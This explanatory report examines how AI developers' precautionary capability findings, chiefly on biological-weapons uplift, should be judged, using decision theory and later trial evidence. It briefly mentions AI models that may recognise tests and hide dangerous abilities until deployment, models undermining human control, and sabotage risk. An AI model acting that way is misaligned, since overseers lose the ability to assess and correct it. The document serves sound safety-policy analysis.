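# Repeated precautionary findings and the credibility of AI capability thresholds

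## What are capability thresholds and precautionary findings?

When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections" it was applying. Those protections guarded against theft of the model and its use to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model was safely below a capability threshold it had set in advance, so it chose to act as though the model might be above that threshold.

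A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, along with the response they promise at each one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies.

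A precautionary finding is a decision to treat a model as having reached a threshold because the developer cannot rule out that it has. Claude Opus 4 is one example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

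### From threat model to safeguards

A safety framework is essentially a developer's promise to take specified measures if a model has certain capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this promise in terms taken from older risky industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One indicator tracks the risk and another tracks the strength of the controls. Once the risk indicator passes a set level, the controls must also reach a set level. A developer that cannot meet this requirement should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

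OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps in some detail, and its biological threshold shows how they fit together. The first step is a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how. In biology, one concern is people outside any state programme who would carry out an attack with a known agent if they had the skill. OpenAI tracks only severe harms, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only those that earlier tools did not already make feasible.

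OpenAI derives the threshold from the threat model. A model reaches the threshold by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who is trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021, so a model that merely repeats what a search engine would have found then does not qualify. Uplift is researchers' term for how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it.

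OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, using a version that almost never refuses a question. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. If the results leave doubt, slower studies can follow, such as probing by experts or wet-lab trials.

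OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the results and any other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. Senior management then accepts or rejects its recommendations. If the model is found to have crossed the threshold, OpenAI cannot deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

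The weak step in this process is going from test results to the threshold, because the threshold concerns what a person could do with the model's help, while most of the tests measure what the model can answer. A model might answer the questions very well and still be of little use to a novice with no laboratory experience. It might also do badly only because the testers did not draw out its full ability. OpenAI therefore treats the scores as indications and leaves the determination to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. As a result, even an outsider who has read every published score cannot work out the finding from the scores alone.

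### Ruling out and ruling in

A developer rules a capability in by showing that the model has it, and rules it out by showing that the model lacks it. Ruling a capability out is usually harder, because a model may fail a test due to flaws in the test rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting and tools keep appearing after release. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after deployment.

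Some models therefore fall into a middle group, where the evidence doesn't clearly show whether they have a capability. How a framework treats these models depends on where it puts the burden of proof. If stronger safeguards apply only once the capability has been ruled in, every model in the group ships under the old safeguards until somebody demonstrates the danger. If the capability must instead be ruled out, uncertainty is enough to trigger the stronger safeguards, so every model in the group gets them.

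Anthropic took the second course in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss emerging risks or be too conservative relative to the danger the threshold was meant to address. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to move to a higher standard of protection whenever it had not yet determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. The policy also allowed the company to apply a higher standard voluntarily when it was not sure a model needed one.

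Under a rule-out requirement, a developer can lose its case that a model is safe well before anyone can make a case that it is dangerous. As models improve, they start to pass the simpler tests. Each pass removes a reason to think the capability is absent, but it may do little to show that the capability is present. The length of the interval between losing the first case and having the second depends on how good the tests are as well as on how good the model is.

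Anthropic (2026) described a similar case in February 2026, involving a different threshold, for AI systems that speed up AI research. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It did not declare a precautionary finding, but it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, so as not to rely on those assessments alone. A developer in doubt can therefore take some of the precautions without announcing that a model has reached a threshold.

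Developers do sometimes rule a capability in, as OpenAI clearly did in 2026. Its threshold for the most dangerous level of hacking ability covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Twenty-five days later, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

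Computer security is well suited to this kind of proof because an attack on a test machine either works or fails, and testers can wipe the machine afterwards. Biological findings have to rely on proxies, such as written questions, expert opinion and laboratory exercises with harmless materials, because no developer can responsibly ask a novice to build and release a pathogen, so these findings can stay in the middle group for a long time.

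### The levels in the three frameworks

Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards, not a grade of model. Its main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. More than 100 security controls also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft.

The thresholds that call for these safeguards have been renamed over the years, and the two for chemical and biological weapons are now called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. In Anthropic's July 2026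 wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The company promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections at CB-1, and to extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses at CB-2.

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological or chemical agent. A Critical model opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for example by helping an expert create a dangerous new agent. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model to the public. It requires them for a Critical model during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

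Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations", tests that it would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an alert threshold below each of these levels. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If the model is found to be far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

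A Google alert and an Anthropic precautionary finding therefore both respond to uncertainty, but anyone counting flags across companies should count them separately. The alert starts an inquiry into how close the model is to the threshold, whereas the precautionary finding brings in the full safeguards before the inquiry is finished. Google also has a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harm. One of these levels includes uncertainty in its definition. A model reaches it when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its own situation, that without further safeguards Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". So Google can confirm that a model has reached this level without proving that the model could significantly undermine human control.

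### Trigger and signal

A capability threshold triggers action inside the company, where staff build classifiers, tighten access to the weights, or hold back a release. It also signals to everyone else that something about the newest model has changed. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra did both on the same day. The company paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, and said it was publishing the news to be transparent about a potential shift in capabilities.

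A precautionary finding can serve its purpose as a trigger even if the model later turns out to be harmless, because safeguards can be worth applying before a danger is confirmed. The safeguards still cost money and cause delay, and their classifiers block some legitimate questions by mistake. Uncertainty is more of a problem when the finding is used as a signal. "We cannot rule it out" is less informative than "the model can do it", and how much less depends on how often the developer would reach the same conclusion about a model that lacked the ability.

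The signal also depends on where and how a company discloses its findings. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks they are necessary. Google's commitment is narrower. It aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. In practice it publishes more, including assessments against its levels in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

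A company can also make a finding that few people notice. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points to an Anthropic stock-market filing of 10 November 2026. The company had determined that it met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, based on what it expected from future models. One day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one. The determination was a forecast, so it was not strictly a precautionary finding. The filing was written for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

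Regulators now have reason to pay attention to these signals too. Stelling and colleagues report that California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules, and that developers in the European Union can use a framework to help show that they comply with the AI Act. But after scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, they judged the frameworks better suited to improving a company's own practice than to helping outsiders hold it accountable. The median score was 18 per cent, and no company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

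One precautionary finding causes few problems for this arrangement, but a long run of them raises three concerns. The first is dilution, because a flag may carry little information if developers flag most of their new models. The second is pressure, because a company that keeps paying for safeguards it may not need has a motive to raise the threshold or reword it. The third is that when a company rewrites a threshold, outsiders need a way to tell recalibration from goalpost-moving. Recalibration is a change made because new evidence shows that the old wording was a poor measure of the danger. Goalpost-moving is a change made to avoid the consequences of reaching the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened between versions without clear justification, and that observers cannot easily tell which kind of change they are looking at when companies publish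 no change log or reasons.

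## When is a precautionary finding a false positive?

How much a run of precautionary findings weakens the signal depends partly on how many are false positives, meaning findings that treat a model as having a capability it lacks. False positives are hard to count because a developer can flag a harmless model and still have decided well, and because for many models nobody yet knows whether the capability is there.

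### The cost of each mistake

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. NYU's lecture notes *Signal Detection Theory* use the example of a doctor looking for a tumour on a CT scan. The tumour is either there or not, and the doctor says either yes or no, so there are four possible outcomes. For an AI developer, these are a correct flag, a miss (the model has the capability but the developer does not flag it), a false positive and a correct clearance. The notes distinguish the information in the scan from the doctor's criterion, which is how much evidence the doctor requires before saying yes. Better information can reduce both misses and false positives, but changing the criterion reduces one only by increasing the other.

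The best criterion depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that after testing, a developer thinks there is a probability p that its model has the capability. If it flags the model, it runs a risk of 1 − p that the flag was needless. Call the cost of a needless flag C_fp. It includes the price of the safeguards, the delay, the legitimate questions they block and, if people stop heeding repeated warnings, some loss of credibility for the next one. If the developer does not flag the model, it runs a risk of p that it has missed a real danger, at a cost of C_miss. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

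p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule for any choice between two options. Elkan noted that it can be best to act as if one thing is true even when the opposite is more likely. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it the whole sum and a refusal only annoys a customer.

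If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless flag, the cut-off for flagging a model is a 1/51 chance, or about 2 per cent, that it has the capability. A developer following this rule would flag models with a 3 per cent chance of having the capability, and would be wrong about 97 of every 100 of them. Most findings near the cut-off should therefore turn out false, and a developer whose most doubtful findings usually prove right is waiting too long to make them.

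The American swine flu programme of 1976 had costs in roughly this proportion. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how a new strain, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, made twelve soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey, and President Ford then decided to vaccinate the whole country. The government set aside $135 million. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion, some 52 times as much, so the cut-off was just under 2 per cent. Officials had reason to think the risk was well above that, since they believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

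The epidemic never came, and Hansen and Tickner class the programme as a false positive. The decision to act may still have been sound under the cost rule. However, the true cut-off was higher than the rough figure of 2 per cent, because vaccination would not have prevented every loss in a real pandemic and the programme itself led to some deaths.

The same case shows that a choice between two options can leave out a middle one. One member of the vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Other officials thought distribution would then take too long, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. AI developers also have middle options, such as Google's alert threshold, which starts a closer assessment. A small probability of danger can justify a partial measure that takes little effort, even if it doesn't justify the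 full set of safeguards.

C_miss also depends on how well the safeguards work. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) note in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that a doctor may lose little by failing to diagnose a disease that has no effective treatment. Likewise, if a developer's safeguards would prevent only half the harm from a dangerous model, C_miss is half what it would be if they prevented all of it. In the example above, the cut-off would rise from about 2 per cent to about 4 per cent.

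Kaivanto and Steel also work backwards from a cut-off to the losses that would justify it. A developer that flags a model only when the probability reaches 10 per cent is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad as a needless flag. The developer may never have made this comparison, and Kaivanto and Steel warn against inferring motives from such figures. But they think it fair to ask whose losses a cut-off reflects. In medicine, these could be the patient's, the hospital's or the insurer's. In AI, the developer and its customers bear most of the losses from a needless flag, while a miss could harm people who have never used the model. A company that counted only its own losses would set the cut-off too high. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers say "we cannot rule it out" without giving a probability.

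### How much a flag reveals

The cost rule is about when to act, whereas a flag's value as evidence depends on how often the developer also flags models that lack the capability. Suppose that 10 per cent of models have it, and that a developer's tests flag 95 per cent of those models and 30 per cent of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
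| Has the capability | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Lacks the capability | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 365 | 635 | 1,000 |

Only 95 of the 365 flags are correct, or about 26 per cent. The tests flag 95 per cent of models with the capability and 30 per cent of those without it, so the likelihood ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2. Before the test, the odds that a given model had the capability were 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by 3.2, to about 1 to 2.8, which is the same 26 per cent. A clearance changes the odds more than a flag does, because only 5 of the 635 cleared models, or 0.8 per cent, have the capability.

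Now suppose the tests also flag 95 per cent of the harmless models. The likelihood ratio falls to 1. Only 95 of the 950 flags are correct, so a flagged model has a 10 per cent chance of having the capability, the same as before testing. Clearances are equally uninformative, since 5 of the 50 cleared models have the capability. Kaivanto and Steel compare a test like this to tossing a coin.

These policies can be compared by an error score that counts a needless flag as 1 and a miss as 50. The informative tests score 520, with 270 from needless flags and 250 from the five misses. Flagging every model without testing scores 900, and flagging none scores 5,000. So a developer that is wrong in nearly three of every four flags still does much better than one that flags everything or nothing. The uninformative tests score 1,105, which is worse than flagging everything, so a developer that has only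 those tests should skip them and apply the safeguards to every model.

Real capability tests can drift towards that position as models improve. Righetti, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), says they have a "weird one-directionality" because a fail is more informative than a pass. In one test by the UK AI Safety Institute, models answered hard biology questions about as well as PhD students who had an hour per question and could look things up online. But when the start-up Future House tested models on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, they did far worse than researchers with PhDs.

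Once nearly every new model passes a test, a pass does little to distinguish dangerous models from the rest, and its likelihood ratio approaches 1. Harder tests can distinguish them again, but Righetti worried that developers might run out of harder tests before the evidence was strong enough to justify very costly measures.

The share of models that have the capability also matters. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with tuberculosis. They keep the test and the costs fixed, using a 1971 American estimate that a missed case costs 400 times as much as a needless diagnosis, and change only how common the disease is. In the United States, with 5 cases per 10,000 people, the lowest-cost policy gives a positive result to 1.6 per cent of healthy people and 14 per cent of sick people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, with 87 cases per 10,000, it gives a positive result to 78 per cent of healthy people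 and 96 per cent of sick people. The likelihood ratio, which is the rate among sick people divided by the rate among healthy people, is about 8.6 in the United States but only 1.2 in Lusaka, so a positive result there carries almost no information about whether someone is sick.

The cost rule explains why. If a miss is 400 times as harmful as a needless diagnosis, the cut-off is about a 0.25 per cent chance of disease. People in Lusaka are on average above it before anyone tests them, so a doctor should treat them unless the test gives a good reason not to. A developer that requires itself to rule a capability out, as Anthropic has done since October 2024, is in much the same position. As models improve, the prior chance that a new one has the capability rises, and once it passes the cut-off, the developer should flag by default. A sensible policy can therefore produce a high rate of flags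 even though outsiders learn very little from each one. Kaivanto and Steel assume a fairly weak test, one that would score a random sick person above a random healthy one about 76 per cent of the time, and a better test could keep the flags informative.

### Early findings

The table above treats models as separate draws from a pool. But developers release models in series, most of them stronger than the last, and a capability that appears in one release will usually be there in the next. Suppose a developer releases six models, each stronger than the last, and makes a precautionary finding on the second and every later one. The fifth is the first to have the capability. Three of the five findings are then wrong about their own model, and the developer misses no model that has the capability. As a warning about the trend, however, the first finding was right and came three releases early.

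Economists who study currency crises face a similar problem. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed a system that monitors economic indicators and treats an unusual value as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. A signal counts as good if a crisis occurs within that window and as noise otherwise. Edison (2000) tested and extended the system at the US Federal Reserve in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, and ranked the indicators by their noise-to-signal ratio. This ratio is the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one, which is the inverse of a likelihood ratio.

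The choice of window can change the verdict on an AI finding. If the six releases come four months apart, the developer's findings on the second, third and fourth models come 12, eight and four months before the real crossing. With a 24-month window, all three are good warnings. With a six-month window, only the finding on the fourth model is. Edison concedes that the choice of 24 months was somewhat arbitrary. For AI, fixing the window in advance matters more than its exact length, because capabilities keep rising and, without a time limit, almost any false positive will eventually look like an early warning.

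Edison's results also show how long runs of signals can make an indicator look more reliable than it is. The real exchange rate had the best noise-to-signal ratio of all the indicators, partly because currencies were overvalued for long periods before several crises and each month in those periods counted as another good signal. It gave no signal before many other crises, and it ranked only fifteenth by the share of crises signalled. A developer that repeats its finding with every release could likewise build up many successes that all precede the same crossing. The finding on the third model in the example rests largely on the same reasons as the finding on the second, so the two are not independent evidence.

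Some developers aim to flag a model before it reaches a capability threshold, as Google does with its alert thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how developers measure the distance between an alert threshold and the capability threshold, in months or in effective computing power used for training. A flag at the alert threshold is not a false positive just because the model turns out to be below the capability threshold.

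Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4 reflected both the model's test results and the expected capabilities of later models. In its activation report, Anthropic wrote that the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, and that the company could therefore no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. But Anthropic had already decided to prepare the safeguards because it expected models in the near future to come closer to the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) adds that an early launch let the company develop and test the protections before it needed them. If so, the spending on safeguards was partly useful even if Claude Opus 4 did not need them. The benefit of practice should shrink with each repetition, so it is a weaker defence for a fifth precautionary finding than for a first.

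### Unresolved findings

When a developer says it cannot rule out a capability, it is describing its evidence, so the statement can be true even if the model lacks the capability. Similarly, a doctor can truthfully tell a healthy patient that a scan does not rule out cancer, and a later test showing that the patient is well does not make that statement wrong.

A developer can still be wrong when it says it cannot rule out a capability, for instance if it misjudged evidence that was already sufficient to do so. The statement can also be true only because the developer never ran an affordable test that would have settled the question. Outsiders judging a finding therefore have to consider how hard the developer tried to rule out the capability, as well as what the model could do.

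Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, proposed that a regulatory false positive is a case in which regulators acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner set the minimum for high confidence at 67 per cent. They then applied the definition to 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and only four met it: the swine flu programme, warning labels on saccharin, limits on food irradiation and a decision to plant extra corn for fear of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Another third were still unresolved, and the critics had taken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

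The figure of four out of 88 does not measure how often precautions turn out to be needless, because the list came from critics' examples rather than a sample of all precautionary decisions, and the definition excludes every case that science has not settled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced, but this count cannot support that conclusion. It does show that people who allege a false alarm often cannot prove one. Developers likewise cannot count the unsettled cases as correct findings, since a finding that nobody has refuted may still be wrong.

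A precautionary finding is false if later evidence gives high confidence that the model lacked the capability. It is early if it was false about that model but a later model crossed the threshold within a period set in advance. Until the evidence is strong enough to show whether the model had the capability, the finding is unresolved and should not count for or against the developer.

Waiting may not show whether a precautionary finding was a false positive, because safeguards can prevent the harm that would have shown the danger was real. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a warning, the less credit it gets afterwards. One critic had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never happened. Tabarrok replies that it never happened partly because of the Montreal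 Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

If no attack occurs in the year after a precautionary finding about an AI model, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Even if the model had no safeguards, a year with no attack would be weak evidence that it was harmless. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has the capability, and a 5 per cent chance each year that a capable, unprotected model leads to an attack. A year with no attack lowers the 10 per cent only to about 9.5. If safeguards would stop nine out of ten such attacks, the estimate barely changes. By contrast, the drawbacks of the safeguards are obvious to every user whose question is blocked.

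### Can anyone prove a finding wrong?

A sceptic can object that a finding nobody can prove wrong is not really a finding. If years without an incident do not count against it, and "we cannot rule it out" stays true whatever the model can do, a developer could repeat the same announcement indefinitely without risk of error. The public would learn that the company was being cautious, but nothing about the model.

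Safeguards can keep a dangerous capability from causing visible harm, but researchers can still test for it on a version of the model without safeguards. Righetti sketches what he calls a "gold standard" test for biology. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a laboratory like one someone might set up in a garage, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. If both groups did badly, there would be a strong case that the finding was a false positive. If both did well, the danger would be serious, but the model would not be adding much to it.

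Studies like this can also leave a finding unresolved. Suppose that 5 per cent of the internet group would succeed and that using the model doubles that to 10 per cent. With 50 people in each group, researchers should expect two or three successes without the model and five with it, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Researchers also need to agree beforehand on what result would matter. Righetti asks whether a success rate of 5 per cent would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50 per cent, but does not answer the question.

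Later models offer another check. If a good study finds that a stronger successor gives novices no meaningful help, its weaker predecessors very probably gave none either, so a single result could show that a whole run of findings were false positives. If the successor does help, the earlier findings could have been either correct or premature, and researchers would have to test the older models to find out. Those tests would have to use the tools available when the models were released, since better tools may let an old model do things it could not do then.

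The objection does not apply to precautionary findings in general, but it does apply to any that a developer never tests in this way. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to continue evaluating Claude Opus 4, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. This left the finding open to correction, but Anthropic did not specify in the announcement which result would lead to that conclusion or set a date for reaching it. Without those details, a developer can leave a finding unresolved for as long as it likes.

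## Did later evidence bear out the biological-weapons findings?

Studies published since May 2025 have not settled whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help a novice to make a biological weapon. They provide even less evidence about the two models that OpenAI flagged that summer. Researchers did learn a good deal about how much AI models of that period could help novices, but the results depended heavily on whether the novices worked at a computer or in a laboratory. Anthropic, which had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 had the capability, has since judged that a much later model does.

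### The findings of 2025

The most direct evidence on Claude Opus 4 came from a trial that Anthropic ran before the model's release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

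The control group scored 25 per cent on average. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42 per cent. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. In its threat analysis, it had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at five times. Anthropic considered Opus 4's result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule the capability out, but it did rule it out for Sonnet 4.

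The trial was too small to measure the model's uplift with any precision. Anthropic reported a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way for the scores of both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the true uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times, a range that includes both thresholds.

The trial was also better suited to clearing a model than to showing that it was dangerous. Because the control group scored 25 per cent, even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, below the five-times threshold. Anthropic had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

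Claude Opus 4's other results were mixed. It scored 83 per cent on one long virology task that it carried out by itself and 72 per cent on another. Anthropic took scores below 50 per cent as ruling the capability out and scores above 80 per cent as ruling it in. Opus 4 beat the average expert on a set of virology questions, but so had its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it outperformed experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27. Deloitte's experts thought that the model substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but they also saw it make critical errors that would have stopped many people. Every participant in the uplift trial had at least one critical failure in their plan.

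Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that some outside testers had found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. The company did not rule out returning to ASL-2, its baseline set of safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the system as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Three weeks later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5.

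ChatGPT agent's biological test results were similar to those of o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. All the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 per cent, so the test could not distinguish the new model from ones OpenAI had considered safe. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than any earlier model but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs.

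SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI, also found that it performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. SecureBio picked ten very hard questions of this kind that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if none looked important alone. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it makes the finding hard to check on its own. If a later study showed that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help novices, then o3, which had nearly the same scores on many tests, might also have deserved a High rating. If a study instead found that o3 could not meaningfully help novices, the main remaining worry about the agent would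 be its skill at searching.

OpenAI also relied on expert opinion. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse questions. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and other people with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the agent gave some wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. None of this was a controlled comparison of people with and without the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

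Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts for its Gemini models need a different kind of follow-up, because an alert only starts a closer assessment. Anyone checking an alert would have to find out how far the model was from the critical level and what Google did next.

### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) pointed out that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Righetti, who had sketched the "gold standard" test for biology, became a senior author of a similar randomised trial.

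The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large AI developers share safety research. Anthropic said in the Opus 4 system card that it had funded longer-term studies of laboratory skills but did not name them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use it along with the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers. Between June and August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory,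 working alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent respectively. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore some evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

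The AI group did do better on partial measures. More of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-culture task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was a little wider and was statistically significant.

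Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies in that range. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

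The upper ends of both intervals fall below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable. If the trial were directly comparable with that limit, it would make the Opus 4 finding a false positive, with more than the 67 per cent confidence that Hansen and Tickner set as their minimum. But Anthropic's limit applied to the whole path to a weapon, whereas the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did with the tasks tested. The participants also worked on those tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project.

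The participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. But participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more practice with the models might not have changed the results much.

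The trial counts against the Opus 4 finding, but not strongly enough to overturn it. It is better evidence about real laboratory work than a two-day planning exercise with eight to ten people in each group. It also supports some of the doubts Anthropic originally expressed about how much hands-on skill mattered and how uplift on a test would carry over to the real world.

A second study from February 2026 had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

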